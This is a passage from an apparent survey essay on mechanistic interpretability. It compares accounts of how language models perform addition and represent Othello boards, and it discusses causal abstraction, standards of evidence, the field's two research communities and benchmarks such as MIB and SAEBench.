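| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The line then separates 95 from 195. No step carries the one, because the circle with period 100 already takes both digits into account.

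In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the final token. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this with a variant of activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt with a different first number, then patched in the helix's approximation of the right number's activation rather than the saved activation itself. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21. The real activation raised it by 8.34, a general-purpose approximation of the same size by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the shape isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

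The account also explains GPT-J's mistakes. If each circle contributes the cosine of the angle between a candidate and the true sum, then for a true sum of 95, 95 scores 4, 85 scores 3.81 and 94 scores 1.12. The highest-scoring wrong answers are therefore off by ten. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, that number is ten too low 45.7 per cent of the time and ten too high 27.9 per cent of the time. Failing to carry would also give answers that are ten too low, but answers ten too low were no more common in sums that needed a carry.

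Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the central step, in which the model gets from the two helices to the helix for the sum. They suspect that the MLP blocks do this with trigonometric identities. Their fit for the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B, so they think Llama may use other methods as well. The helix did worse than the general-purpose approximation for multiplying by 1.5, so it doesn't capture everything the model stores about a number.

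### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also started from circuits but came to a different conclusion. They studied all four arithmetic operations, with numbers from 0 to 300, in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama 3 8B, they used patching to find a circuit made up of a few attention heads and the MLP blocks, with a faithfulness of 0.96. They then trained linear probes to read the answer from each layer and position. The probes did well only at the final position, from about the middle of the network onwards, so the team looked for the mechanism in the later MLP blocks.

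About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for the circuit to work. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the prompt and saw simple patterns. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active when the sum is between about 240 and 270. Another is active when a number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Neuron 10226 in layer 16 is active when the first number is at most 50 and the second is at most 100, so it should be active on 36 + 59.

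Each neuron changes the scores of possible answers only slightly, but the changes add up. For 36 + 59, one hypothetical neuron raises the score of every answer from 90 to 99, another raises answers that end in 5, and a third raises odd answers. All three raise the correct answer, 95, while two raise 85 and 105, and only one raises 94 or 96. Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics*, and argue that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor recall memorised sums.

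Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one heuristic. This is less impressive because the list of heuristics is long and the test for a match is loose. The list includes 83 possible remainder patterns for any one number, along with many overlapping ranges, and a neuron counts as a match if the heuristic picks out 60 per cent of the prompts that activate it most. Nikankin and colleagues also say that the categories are human ones.

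The deletions are better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts it applied to, which started at 95 per cent, by an average of 29 percentage points. It usually lowered accuracy less on other prompts. Removing neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from the heuristics that applied brought accuracy close to zero.

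### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published an account of a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the company's online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They used *attribution graphs*, which trace a single output back to the features behind it. Researchers make one in three stages:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads from one layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.
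2. They run a prompt and record which features are active.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and keep the connections that matter most.

The graph describes the substitute, an imperfect copy of the original model. When transcoder features replace the model's MLP blocks, its output stays the same in about half of cases, according to a companion article in the Transformer Circuits Thread. So researchers treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

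For 36 + 59, the graph has two paths. On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for sums near 92. On the precise path, features for numbers that end in 9 lead to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. As with the helix, there is no carrying, provided that the rough estimate is less than five away from the true sum. (When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method, including the carried one.)

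Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup-table feature because it gives the last digit of the sum for that pair of digits. It is also active outside plain sums. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps to predict the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, as expected if that feature supplies the last digit of 9 + 9.

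### The accounts side by side

The four studies differ in almost everything except the operation:

| Study | Models | Numbers | Main intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2 XL with extra training on addition | 0–260 | Filtering waves out of layers' outputs |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0–99 | Patching in fitted helices |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | 0–300 | Deleting neurons by heuristic |
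| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0–99 | Suppressing and swapping features |

Even the same model behaved differently in two of the studies. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums right and 23 per cent of Nikankin's. The prompts were different, and about nine in ten of Nikankin's pairs include a number of 100 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found signs that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers separately from smaller ones, so the two teams may have studied partly different mechanisms.

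Some of the findings follow from others. If numbers lie on a circle with period 10, the ten last digits are ten points on that circle, and a straight line can separate any one of them from the other nine. A linear probe for whether a number ends in 5 must then succeed, unless the rest of the activation obscures the circle. But a successful probe doesn't imply a circle, because the probe would succeed equally well if the model stored the ten digits along ten unrelated directions.

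A helix can also produce heuristic neurons. If $s$ is the sum, a neuron that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi(s-5)}{10} - 0.9\right)$$

is active only when $s$ ends in 5. The nearest misses, sums that end in 4 or 6, have a cosine of 0.81, which is below the threshold. Nikankin and colleagues would label this neuron as a last-digit heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading the period-10 circle. Both would be right.

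The same trick gives a lookup table. For the two numbers $a$ and $b$, the unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi(a-6)}{10} + \cos\frac{2\pi(b-9)}{10} - 1.9\right)$$

is active only when $a$ ends in 6 and $b$ ends in 9. A network with enough units like this one could get from the two helices to the helix for the sum without calculating a trigonometric identity. So the lookup features in Haiku may be the kind of thing that is missing from the account of GPT-J. The helix would describe what the model stores before and after the addition, and the lookup features would describe how it gets from one to the other. This is a guess, since the two findings come from different models.

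Evidence from GPT-J gives it some support. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the 1 per cent of neurons that mattered most and approximated each one's input as a sum of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. When they put these approximations into the model and set the other neurons to their average values, the model did about 75 per cent as well as with the real inputs. A neuron that applies a threshold to a sum of waves would look much like a heuristic when its activity is plotted.

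The two teams also roughly agree on where GPT-J computes the answer. Nikankin's team could read it with probes from about layer 17, and Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to trace the computation of the sum to MLP blocks 14 to 18. This is a small case of a probe and an intervention giving similar results on the same network.

Their explanations of errors are also consistent, though neither team tested the other's. Llama 3 8B had more matching heuristic neurons for the sums it got wrong than for the ones it got right, but those neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less. Kantamneni and Tegmark also attribute GPT-J's errors to the last stage, where the model turns the sum into scores.

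### Where they conflict

The clearest disagreement is about attention. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it does most of the calculation of remainders, while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that in GPT-J it mostly moves numbers around. Of the 20 most important heads, 11 carry the original numbers to the final token, 5 pass on the finished sum, and only 4 might help to calculate it. Both teams may be right about their own model, because only one of the models had extra training on addition.

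The dispute over whether models use an algorithm is harder to settle, partly because "algorithm" is vague. Nikankin and colleagues call the earlier Fourier account "only a partial view" of a mechanism that involves many other rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe Nikankin's paper as claiming that models use heuristics "rather than a definite algorithm". The accounts really conflict if the rules are independent, with each one adding to the scores without using a shared representation of the sum. The clock account requires 36 + 59 and 37 + 58 to reach the same point on the same helix before the model can answer.

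Haiku seems to combine heuristics with an algorithm. Its separate feature for adding 6 and 9 looks like a heuristic, but it feeds into a general feature for sums that end in 5. Lindsey and colleagues changed this lookup feature, which changed the later features and, through them, the answer. One could reasonably describe this as an algorithm with a lookup table in the middle.

A real conflict is most likely in Llama. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fit for the sum was weakest there, and they note that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B differ in pattern from those in GPT-J. They suggest the cause may be Llama's more complicated MLP blocks, in which one signal multiplies another. However, Nikankin's team reports similar results for Llama and GPT-J.

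The answer may differ between models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models from scratch on addition and found that what they learned depended on how numbers were split into tokens. When numbers took up several tokens, the models had to calculate remainders and learned circles. When each number was one token, several strategies worked, and which representation a model learned depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts its weights. All the studies of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama used numbers that fit in one token, so a study that found a helix in one of these models and a study that found none in another could both be right.

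*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) discusses the Fourier and heuristic accounts together and finds both consistent with its own view. It doesn't test one against the other, because it is about how to judge a model's competence. But its experiment, which used a linear probe to look for the remainders of the two numbers and of their sum, is relevant to the argument about algorithms. Accuracy collapsed on longer numbers even when the model represented remainders better. A person who knows the school method can add numbers of any length. By that standard, a helix that covers only the numbers seen in training isn't a robust algorithm either.

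### The board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers also have to guess what the model represents, but for a board game they can write down the right answer for every position. In Othello, played on an 8 × 8 board, players trap their opponent's discs and flip them to their own colour. Othello-GPT is a small transformer with 25 million weights, trained on about 20 million random games to predict legal moves. It receives only the list of moves, not the board.

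In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square on the board was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be right 53 per cent of the time. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with a hidden layer did well, so the model seemed to store the board in a nonlinear form. This appeared to conflict with the view that networks represent features as directions.

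*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) changed only the labels, marking each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes were highly accurate by the fourth layer. Changing the activations for a square also changed which moves the model predicted as legal. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) used the same labels and found that a linear probe worked even on a one-layer version of the model.

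A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours". The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = t\,m$$

Suppose the model stores $t$ and $m$ along separate directions. A linear probe for colour needs numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that make $\alpha t + \beta m + \gamma$ positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Black discs have $t = m = 1$ or $t = m = -1$, and adding those two cases gives $2\gamma > 0$. White discs have $t$ and $m$ of opposite signs, and adding those cases gives $2\gamma < 0$. Both can't be true, so every linear probe fails. A probe with a hidden layer can succeed because it can compute $|t + m| - 1$, which equals $c$ in all four cases.

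The two probing results are consistent, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other. A linear probe for colour should work well if it is trained only on black's turns. The results seemed to disagree about how the model stores the board because the researchers described discs by colour, as people usually do.

The results from SAEs are harder to reconcile. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), by Du, Hong, Imran and colleagues, used both linear probes and SAEs on the model. It cites a 2024 report by Robert Aizi that, according to its title, found only 9 of 180 board-state features (5 per cent) with SAEs. Linear probes can read the same board accurately.

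The labels could again be the cause. A latent that is active exactly when a disc is "mine" would score badly against colour labels, because it can't distinguish black from white over a whole game. But sparsity is probably a bigger problem. Every square is always black, white or empty, so an SAE with one latent for each state of each square would need 64 active latents at every move. Training an SAE to keep that number low favours latents for common combinations of squares instead. Those latents might describe the board quite well but still fail a test for one latent per square.

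Nikankin and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found that Othello-GPT also uses a bag of heuristics to work out legal moves. The model therefore seems to have both a representation of the board that a linear probe can read and a large collection of narrow rules that produce or use it. Few people would say that these two findings contradict each other, so we should be more cautious about seeing a contradiction between the helix and the heuristics.

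### A fair comparison

The studies of addition nearly allow a comparison on GPT-J, but no two of them used the same model with the same prompts. Outside addition, the interpretability company Goodfire took a step towards a comparison in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, which applied cross-layer transcoders to a simple mechanism and referred back to an earlier circuit for comparing the size of two numbers in GPT-2. Goodfire reports that the transcoders found interesting structure, but it also sees hints that different sparse models may break a mechanism down in different ways.

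GPT-J would suit a full comparison because there is evidence for both the helix and the heuristics in that model. Researchers would need to use one prompt format, one range of numbers and one set of sums that the model gets right. They could begin by counting the neurons that appear on both Kantamneni and Tegmark's list and Nikankin's. Each list contains about 1 per cent of the neurons in the layers it covers, so even a modest overlap would be far above chance.

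The harder part is finding an intervention for which the accounts make different predictions. One could delete the neurons that are most active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. If the model uses separate rules for different pairs of last digits, it should then get 26 + 39 wrong but still get 27 + 38 right, although both equal 65. If one general rotation handles every pair, accuracy should fall about equally on both sums.

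If only 26 + 39 fails, researchers would still need to check the helix. If lookup neurons build the helix, the activation at the final token should lose its position on the period-10 circle but keep its position on the period-100 circle, and the model's wrong answers should still be near 65. The helix and the heuristics would then be two descriptions of one mechanism. If the answer is wrong while the helix for the sum stays intact, the model must also be using a route that bypasses the helix.

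Researchers should test probes and SAEs in the same way. Given the lesson from Othello, they should score a method on other versions of the labels, such as the last digit of the sum, its remainder on division by 5, and whether the sum needs a carry, before concluding that it has missed a property. They should also count a few latents together as a match. GPT-J is old and not very good at arithmetic, but anyone can run these tests on it, whereas people outside Anthropic can't download the weights of the more capable Claude 3.5 Haiku.

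## Is there a common language for the three approaches?

The accounts of addition are hard to compare partly because each team described its interventions in its own terms, such as filtering out waves, patching in helices or deleting neurons. The main candidate for a shared description is causal abstraction. A researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be running and matches its variables to parts of the network. If the match is right, changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies this framework to eleven methods, including activation patching, circuit analysis and SAEs.

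### Matching a network to an algorithm

A *high-level algorithm* is a set of variables, each with a rule for calculating it from earlier ones. Suppose the task is to take four numbers, each 0 or 1, and answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm uses two intermediate variables:

- $L$ is true if $x_1 = x_2$.
- $R$ is true if $x_3 = x_4$.
- The answer is "yes" if $L = R$.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that does this task. Its first layer has four units:

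$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$$

Let $p$ be the sum of the first two units and $q$ the sum of the last two. Then $p$ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and $q$ does the same for the second pair. The second layer's units are $\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)$, $p$ and $q$, and the output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p-q| - 0.99(p+q)\big)$$

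This is 0.01 when exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise, so 0 means "yes".

An *alignment map* assigns each variable its own group of units and gives a rule for reading the variable's value from them. Here the natural choice is to match $L$ to the first two units of the first layer and $R$ to the other two. Some units, such as those in the second layer, may have no counterpart in the algorithm.

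The test of an alignment is an *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching carried out on the network and the algorithm in parallel. Take (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base input and (0, 1, 1, 1) as the source:

1. On the base input, $L$ is true and $R$ is false, so the answer is "no".
2. On the source input, $L$ is false. Copying this value into the algorithm's run on the base input makes $L$ and $R$ both false, so the answer becomes "yes".
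3. In the network, the first two units are (0, 0) on the base input and (0, 1) on the source. Copying the source values across makes $p$ and $q$ both 1.
4. The output is then $\mathrm{ReLU}(0 - 1.98) = 0$, which also means "yes".

*Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 pairs of base and source. Here are the scores for three ways of aligning $L$, along with how well someone could read $L$ from the same units:

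| Units matched to $L$ | Best reading accuracy | Swaps that agree | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two units of the first layer | 100% | 256 | 100% |
| First unit of the first layer | 75% | 176 | 69% |
| Third unit of the second layer ($p$) | 100% | 160 | 62.5% |

Even units with no effect on the output would score 50 per cent, because half of all pairs have the same value of $L$ in the base and the source. The bottom two scores are therefore poor.

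The bottom row is a small example of how a probe can read information perfectly without having found the variable. The network does use this unit, but two other second-layer units also depend on $p$, and the swap leaves them unchanged. If both pairs match in the base input but the first pair is mismatched in the source, the swap changes the algorithm's answer to "no" while the network's stays "yes".

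### Probes, latents and circuits as alignments

In a language model, a variable rarely has units of its own. The alignment map may therefore first convert an activation into new coordinates, if the conversion is reversible. Researchers then swap one or more of the new coordinates and convert the result back.

A linear probe supplies such a coordinate. If its direction $w$ has length one, swapping the information along $w$ changes the base activation $h_b$ to

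$$h' = h_b + (w\cdot h_s - w\cdot h_b)\,w$$

where $h_s$ is the source activation. For the Mary and John sentence, the claim would be that $w$ carries the variable "the recipient was named first", and that swapping it has the effect the algorithm predicts. This is a much stronger claim than that a probe can read the variable. *Distributed alignment search* skips the probe and trains a rotation of the activations directly, so that swaps produce the algorithm's answers. Geiger and colleagues report that this method can find the two-pairs algorithm in a trained network whose weights give no hint of it.

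An SAE supplies many coordinates at once. To test whether the latent "repeated name" matches a variable, researchers replace its coefficient with the value from another sentence, decode, and check the model's answer. If the SAE reconstructed every activation perfectly, its encoder and decoder would convert exactly between activations and latents. Real SAEs always leave some error, so Geiger and colleagues treat them as approximate. Researchers must still work out which latents belong to which variable, for instance by training a selector on the results of interventions.

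Geiger and colleagues restate a circuit as an algorithm with just three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the connections outside the circuit are cut. The output is the full network's when the switch is off, and should still show the behaviour the circuit is supposed to explain when the switch is on. This expresses the claim that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, but it omits the most interesting part of Wang and colleagues' account, which is what each class of heads does. To include that, the algorithm would need variables such as "the repeated name", matched to the S-inhibition heads.

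With the fuller version, a probe, a latent and a group of heads can all be candidates for the same variable, so researchers could test them on the same sentences and compare their IIA. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also describes the framework as useful for unifying intervention-based methods, but says to expect only an approximate match in large models.

Steering fits less neatly into a common language because researchers can push an activation to values that no input would produce. This may change the output even along a direction where every input gives the same value. An interchange intervention along that direction would do nothing, because it would replace the base value with an identical source value. Geiger and colleagues conclude that successful steering can show how to control a network without showing how it reasons.

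### Translating between algorithms

Causal abstraction also defines precisely what it means to translate between two accounts. Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the algorithm above with a second one. Both have a variable for whether the first pair matches, but the second algorithm's other variable, $D$, is the final answer, which it computes directly from all four inputs and copies to the output.

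The two algorithms always give the same answers, but they seem to respond differently to interventions. Changing "the first pair matches" flips the first algorithm's answer but not the second's, which comes from $D$. Someone who compared only these experiments might conclude that one of the accounts was wrong.

The conversion rule is that $R$ is true exactly when $L = D$. It has to apply to interventions as well as values. Setting $L$ to false in the first algorithm corresponds to setting "the first pair matches" to false in the second algorithm and recalculating $D$ from that value and the second pair. After this conversion, the two algorithms make the same predictions.

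This is the kind of rule that Kuhn's fifth test requires. It also shows why comparing labels isn't enough, since both algorithms have a variable called "the first pair matches".

### Any network, any algorithm

Philosophers faced an early version of the main objection when they asked what makes a physical system a computer. One answer was that the system's states must map onto a program's states so that each change in the system matches a step of the program. Critics argued that such mappings are too easy to find. David Chalmers responded by requiring the causal relations between the system's parts to match those in the program, a requirement that causal abstraction makes exact.

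Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it still excludes very little if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. In that case, any algorithm for a task matches any network under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
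3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers the swaps researchers normally test, in which the new values come from real inputs or from earlier swaps. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights. The two-pairs network breaks this assumption because (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same first-layer values, so no map could recover the value of $x_1$ from them. The third assumption can fail in theory but seems to hold well enough in practice.

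Roughly, the result holds because a flexible enough map can work as a lookup table. If every input has its own activation, the map can identify the input and assign it the values the algorithm would have. After a swap, the map can convert the altered values into an activation that leads to the right output. The map then contains the algorithm, much as a powerful probe may have learned a task itself.

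Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether training could find such a map, since a proof that one exists doesn't show that it can be found. They used invertible neural networks as their nonlinear maps. On a harder version of the two-pairs task, these maps reached over 80 per cent IIA when applied to networks with random weights.

They then used the IOI task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million weights. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, for whether the giver was the first or second person named. Only the models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent IIA on versions with random weights at every size. The theorem doesn't cover random networks, because they don't solve the task, so these scores are separate evidence that the maps can supply the algorithm themselves.

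Even nonlinear maps failed for an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs, with IIA staying at about 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, because the copied input still seemed to be present in the activations.

### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose as the model improved on IOI and was close to perfect only after full training. An eight-layer nonlinear map had almost perfect IIA at every stage, even before training. Linear maps therefore seem to depend much more on what the network has learned, but they aren't entirely reliable, since their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

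Restricting the framework to linear maps makes it depend on an assumption about how networks represent things. If a linear map fails, the proposed algorithm may be wrong, or the network may store the right variable in a nonlinear form. Geiger and colleagues avoided assuming linearity because they thought it might rule out meaningful structures. Sutter and colleagues find linear maps intuitively appealing in the IOI experiment but say they can't justify the preference formally.

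Whether Othello-GPT "has" a variable for a disc's colour depends partly on which maps researchers allow. A linear map can find a variable for "this disc is mine" but not one for "this disc is black", while a map that can multiply would find both.

The restriction is also hard to reconcile with superposition. A reversible linear map produces exactly as many coordinates as the activation has, which is 768 in GPT-2 small. If the network represents thousands of features, no single map of this kind can give each its own coordinate. Researchers could use a different map for each feature, but swapping one feature might then disturb others, and the claim that the features are separate variables would be only approximately true. The restriction that best keeps the framework from becoming trivial therefore makes it harder to include SAEs.

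Another reply is to require the map to work on new cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the question of what a system computes with generalisation and prediction, and one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports this requirement. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, IIA was low. A map that had found how the model tracks the giver should work with any names.

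This test seems more promising than linearity alone because researchers don't need to know in advance how the network stores a variable. But they still have to choose which new cases count. Sutter and colleagues' maps generalised to unseen sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set wouldn't have exposed the problem.

### Ranking the evidence

Two proposals from 2026 concentrate on what each kind of evidence can support, and leave open which parts of a network are the right ones to study. Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *causal ladder*, which has three rungs:

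| Rung | Question | Example: a model that refuses harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does A go with B? | Can a probe tell from the activations whether the model will refuse? |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Does altering the activations change how often it refuses? |
| Counterfactual | Would changing A have changed B in this case? | What change would have made it refuse a particular request that it answered? |

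Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. An accurate probe gives evidence on the bottom rung, as does an SAE with good reconstruction and well-tested labels. Ablating a circuit gives evidence on the middle rung, but calling the circuit "the" mechanism implies that no other route could produce the behavior, which is a claim on the top rung.

In a pilot study that assigned common verbs to rungs, Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. For example, "encodes" may suggest that the network uses some information when the evidence shows only that a probe can read it. Joshi and colleagues blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings.

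The top rung, counterfactuals, may be easier to reach for neural networks than in medicine. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. It is harder to know what that change means and what to hold fixed while making it. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching answers a counterfactual question.

Their other main idea is *identifiability*, or how far the evidence narrows down the possible explanations. Explanations that fit the available evidence equally well form an *equivalence class*. For example, an autoencoder's latents could be mixed in any reversible way without changing how well it reconstructs, as long as the decoder undoes the mixing. Choosing one version requires a further condition, such as sparsity, and sparsity alone may still leave several.

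How much this matters depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right subspace, while editing a single piece of knowledge needs the right individual elements. Suppose two SAEs cover the same plane with different latents, as seems to happen with some unstable latents. Someone steering within the plane could treat the SAEs as equivalent, but someone editing one fact couldn't.

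This is close to what electricians did when they decided that no experiment could distinguish one electrical fluid from two. It gives a reason to stop arguing about some differences and keep testing others, but it doesn't give a rule for tracing a latent to the attention heads that produce it.

### Five principles

Hu and colleagues offer a procedure for building up a mechanistic claim. They start from the warning that every result depends on how researchers measure it, and add five principles:

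1. Treat the choice of neuron, feature, circuit or something else as a hypothesis. In one part of the brain, researchers could still read a task variable from the whole population after leaving out the individual neurons that responded to it.
2. Check whether later computation uses the information that a representation contains.
3. Distinguish a component's having an effect from its having a particular role. A proposed role should predict which later quantities will change and which won't.
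4. Find out how the roles depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across seeds, tasks or models, and then reconsider the choice made at the start.

An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth principle. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of a motor area show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern soon recovered. When they silenced both, the pattern hadn't recovered by the end of the waiting period. Each side could therefore maintain the pattern and help restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would have revealed little of this arrangement.

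The same reasoning supports deleting the conflicting circuits that EAP-IG and RelP find, separately and together. The fifth principle applies to the clock and the pizza, where the details differ but the abstract algorithm is the same. In both cases, researchers can use the principles to come up with useful experiments, but they still have to explain how the results are connected.

Neither 2026 proposal provides translation in Kuhn's sense. Hu and colleagues' procedure could lead to a translation rule but doesn't contain one, and Joshi and colleagues' equivalence classes help only when two descriptions are interchangeable for some purpose. Causal abstraction can state a full translation rule, but researchers must first agree on which maps to allow.

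The two proposals would help the field more with Kuhn's third test, which is whether researchers agree on what counts as a solution. Like Dalton's chemists, interpretability researchers could agree on what evidence a claim about a circuit needs before they agree on what the circuit's parts are.

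## Do researchers share standards, tools and aims?

Rules of evidence like the ones Joshi, Hu and their colleagues proposed become standards only if people in different groups judge work by them. Kuhn advised finding the groups first. Interpretability has had at least two groups, which studied the same models for several years with little contact.

### Two communities and four meanings of "mechanistic"

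In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the older group to natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text. NLP researchers were publishing analyses of neural language models by 2016 and held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. They did much of the work on probes, including Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and the deletion experiments of Elazar and colleagues.

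The other group first studied image models. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. In 2021 this group turned to language models. Many newcomers came from outside NLP, often because they worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their research on forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, and many NLP researchers didn't know about it. When they started submitting to academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing old methods.

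Saphra and Wiegreffe find that people now use "mechanistic interpretability" to mean four things:

- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network;
- any research on a network's internals;
- any research by the newer community;
- any interpretability research, especially on language models.

The first two meanings describe the research and the third describes who did it, which has led to some odd classifications. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda classified activation patching as mechanistic. It credited the technique to a paper on editing facts in language models, but classified that paper as non-mechanistic. Two earlier papers had already used the technique. A stricter version of the first meaning, which requires a complete causal path from input to output, would exclude induction heads, one of the field's best-known results.

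Many NLP researchers have since adopted the label, partly because it attracts students and funders. They also speak at mechanistic interpretability workshops, but in 2024 the newer community still mostly stayed away from specialist NLP venues. Saphra and Wiegreffe base this history on venues, tutorials and researchers' public posts, and they sort papers by their authors' backgrounds. They don't measure how often the two groups cite each other, so their account is good evidence of a split but weaker evidence of how much it has narrowed.

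### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers who disagree about theory can still test their methods on the same benchmark. In 2025, Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues introduced MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The team has people from both communities, and several members had developed methods or explanations that the field debates, including Geiger (causal abstraction), Hanna (EAP-IG), Nikankin (the bag of heuristics) and Belinkov (probing).

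MIB has two tracks. The first tests methods for finding circuits, on tasks that include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each method ranks a model's components or connections, and the benchmark tests circuits of many sizes. Let $f(k)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the model, where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with everything ablated. MIB uses two scores:

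$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

CPR is higher when a method finds components that help with the task. CMD measures how far a circuit's performance departs from the model's own, so lower is better. Suppose a method leaves out components that lower the right answer's score, such as the negative name-mover heads in the IOI circuit, and its circuits reach a faithfulness of 1.2 at nearly every size. Its CPR is about 1.2, above the full model's 1, but its CMD is about 0.2, worse than the ideal of 0. Using both scores avoids an argument about whether a circuit should do the task well or also copy the model's weaknesses.

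The second track uses interchange interventions to test methods for finding a variable in a model's activations.

On the first track, attribution methods such as EAP-IG and methods that learn which connections to keep did best. On the second, distributed alignment search did best, and SAE latents were no better than the activation's original coordinates. Distributed alignment search had one advantage in this comparison, because it is trained on the variable being tested and an SAE isn't.

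In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop, which comes from the older community, ran a competition based on MIB, a benchmark named after the newer community. Three teams entered the circuit track and one entered the other track, which is a small turnout for a field with hundreds of researchers. However, researchers can also use the benchmark in their own papers, as Arora and colleagues did.

SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, compares SAEs on reconstruction, sparsity, whether a few latents can detect a known concept, whether researchers can change one concept without disturbing others, and how much absorption occurs. Chanin and colleagues had discovered absorption only the year before, so one team's finding soon became a problem for every SAE designer to reduce, as Kuhn would expect in a field that shares its puzzles.

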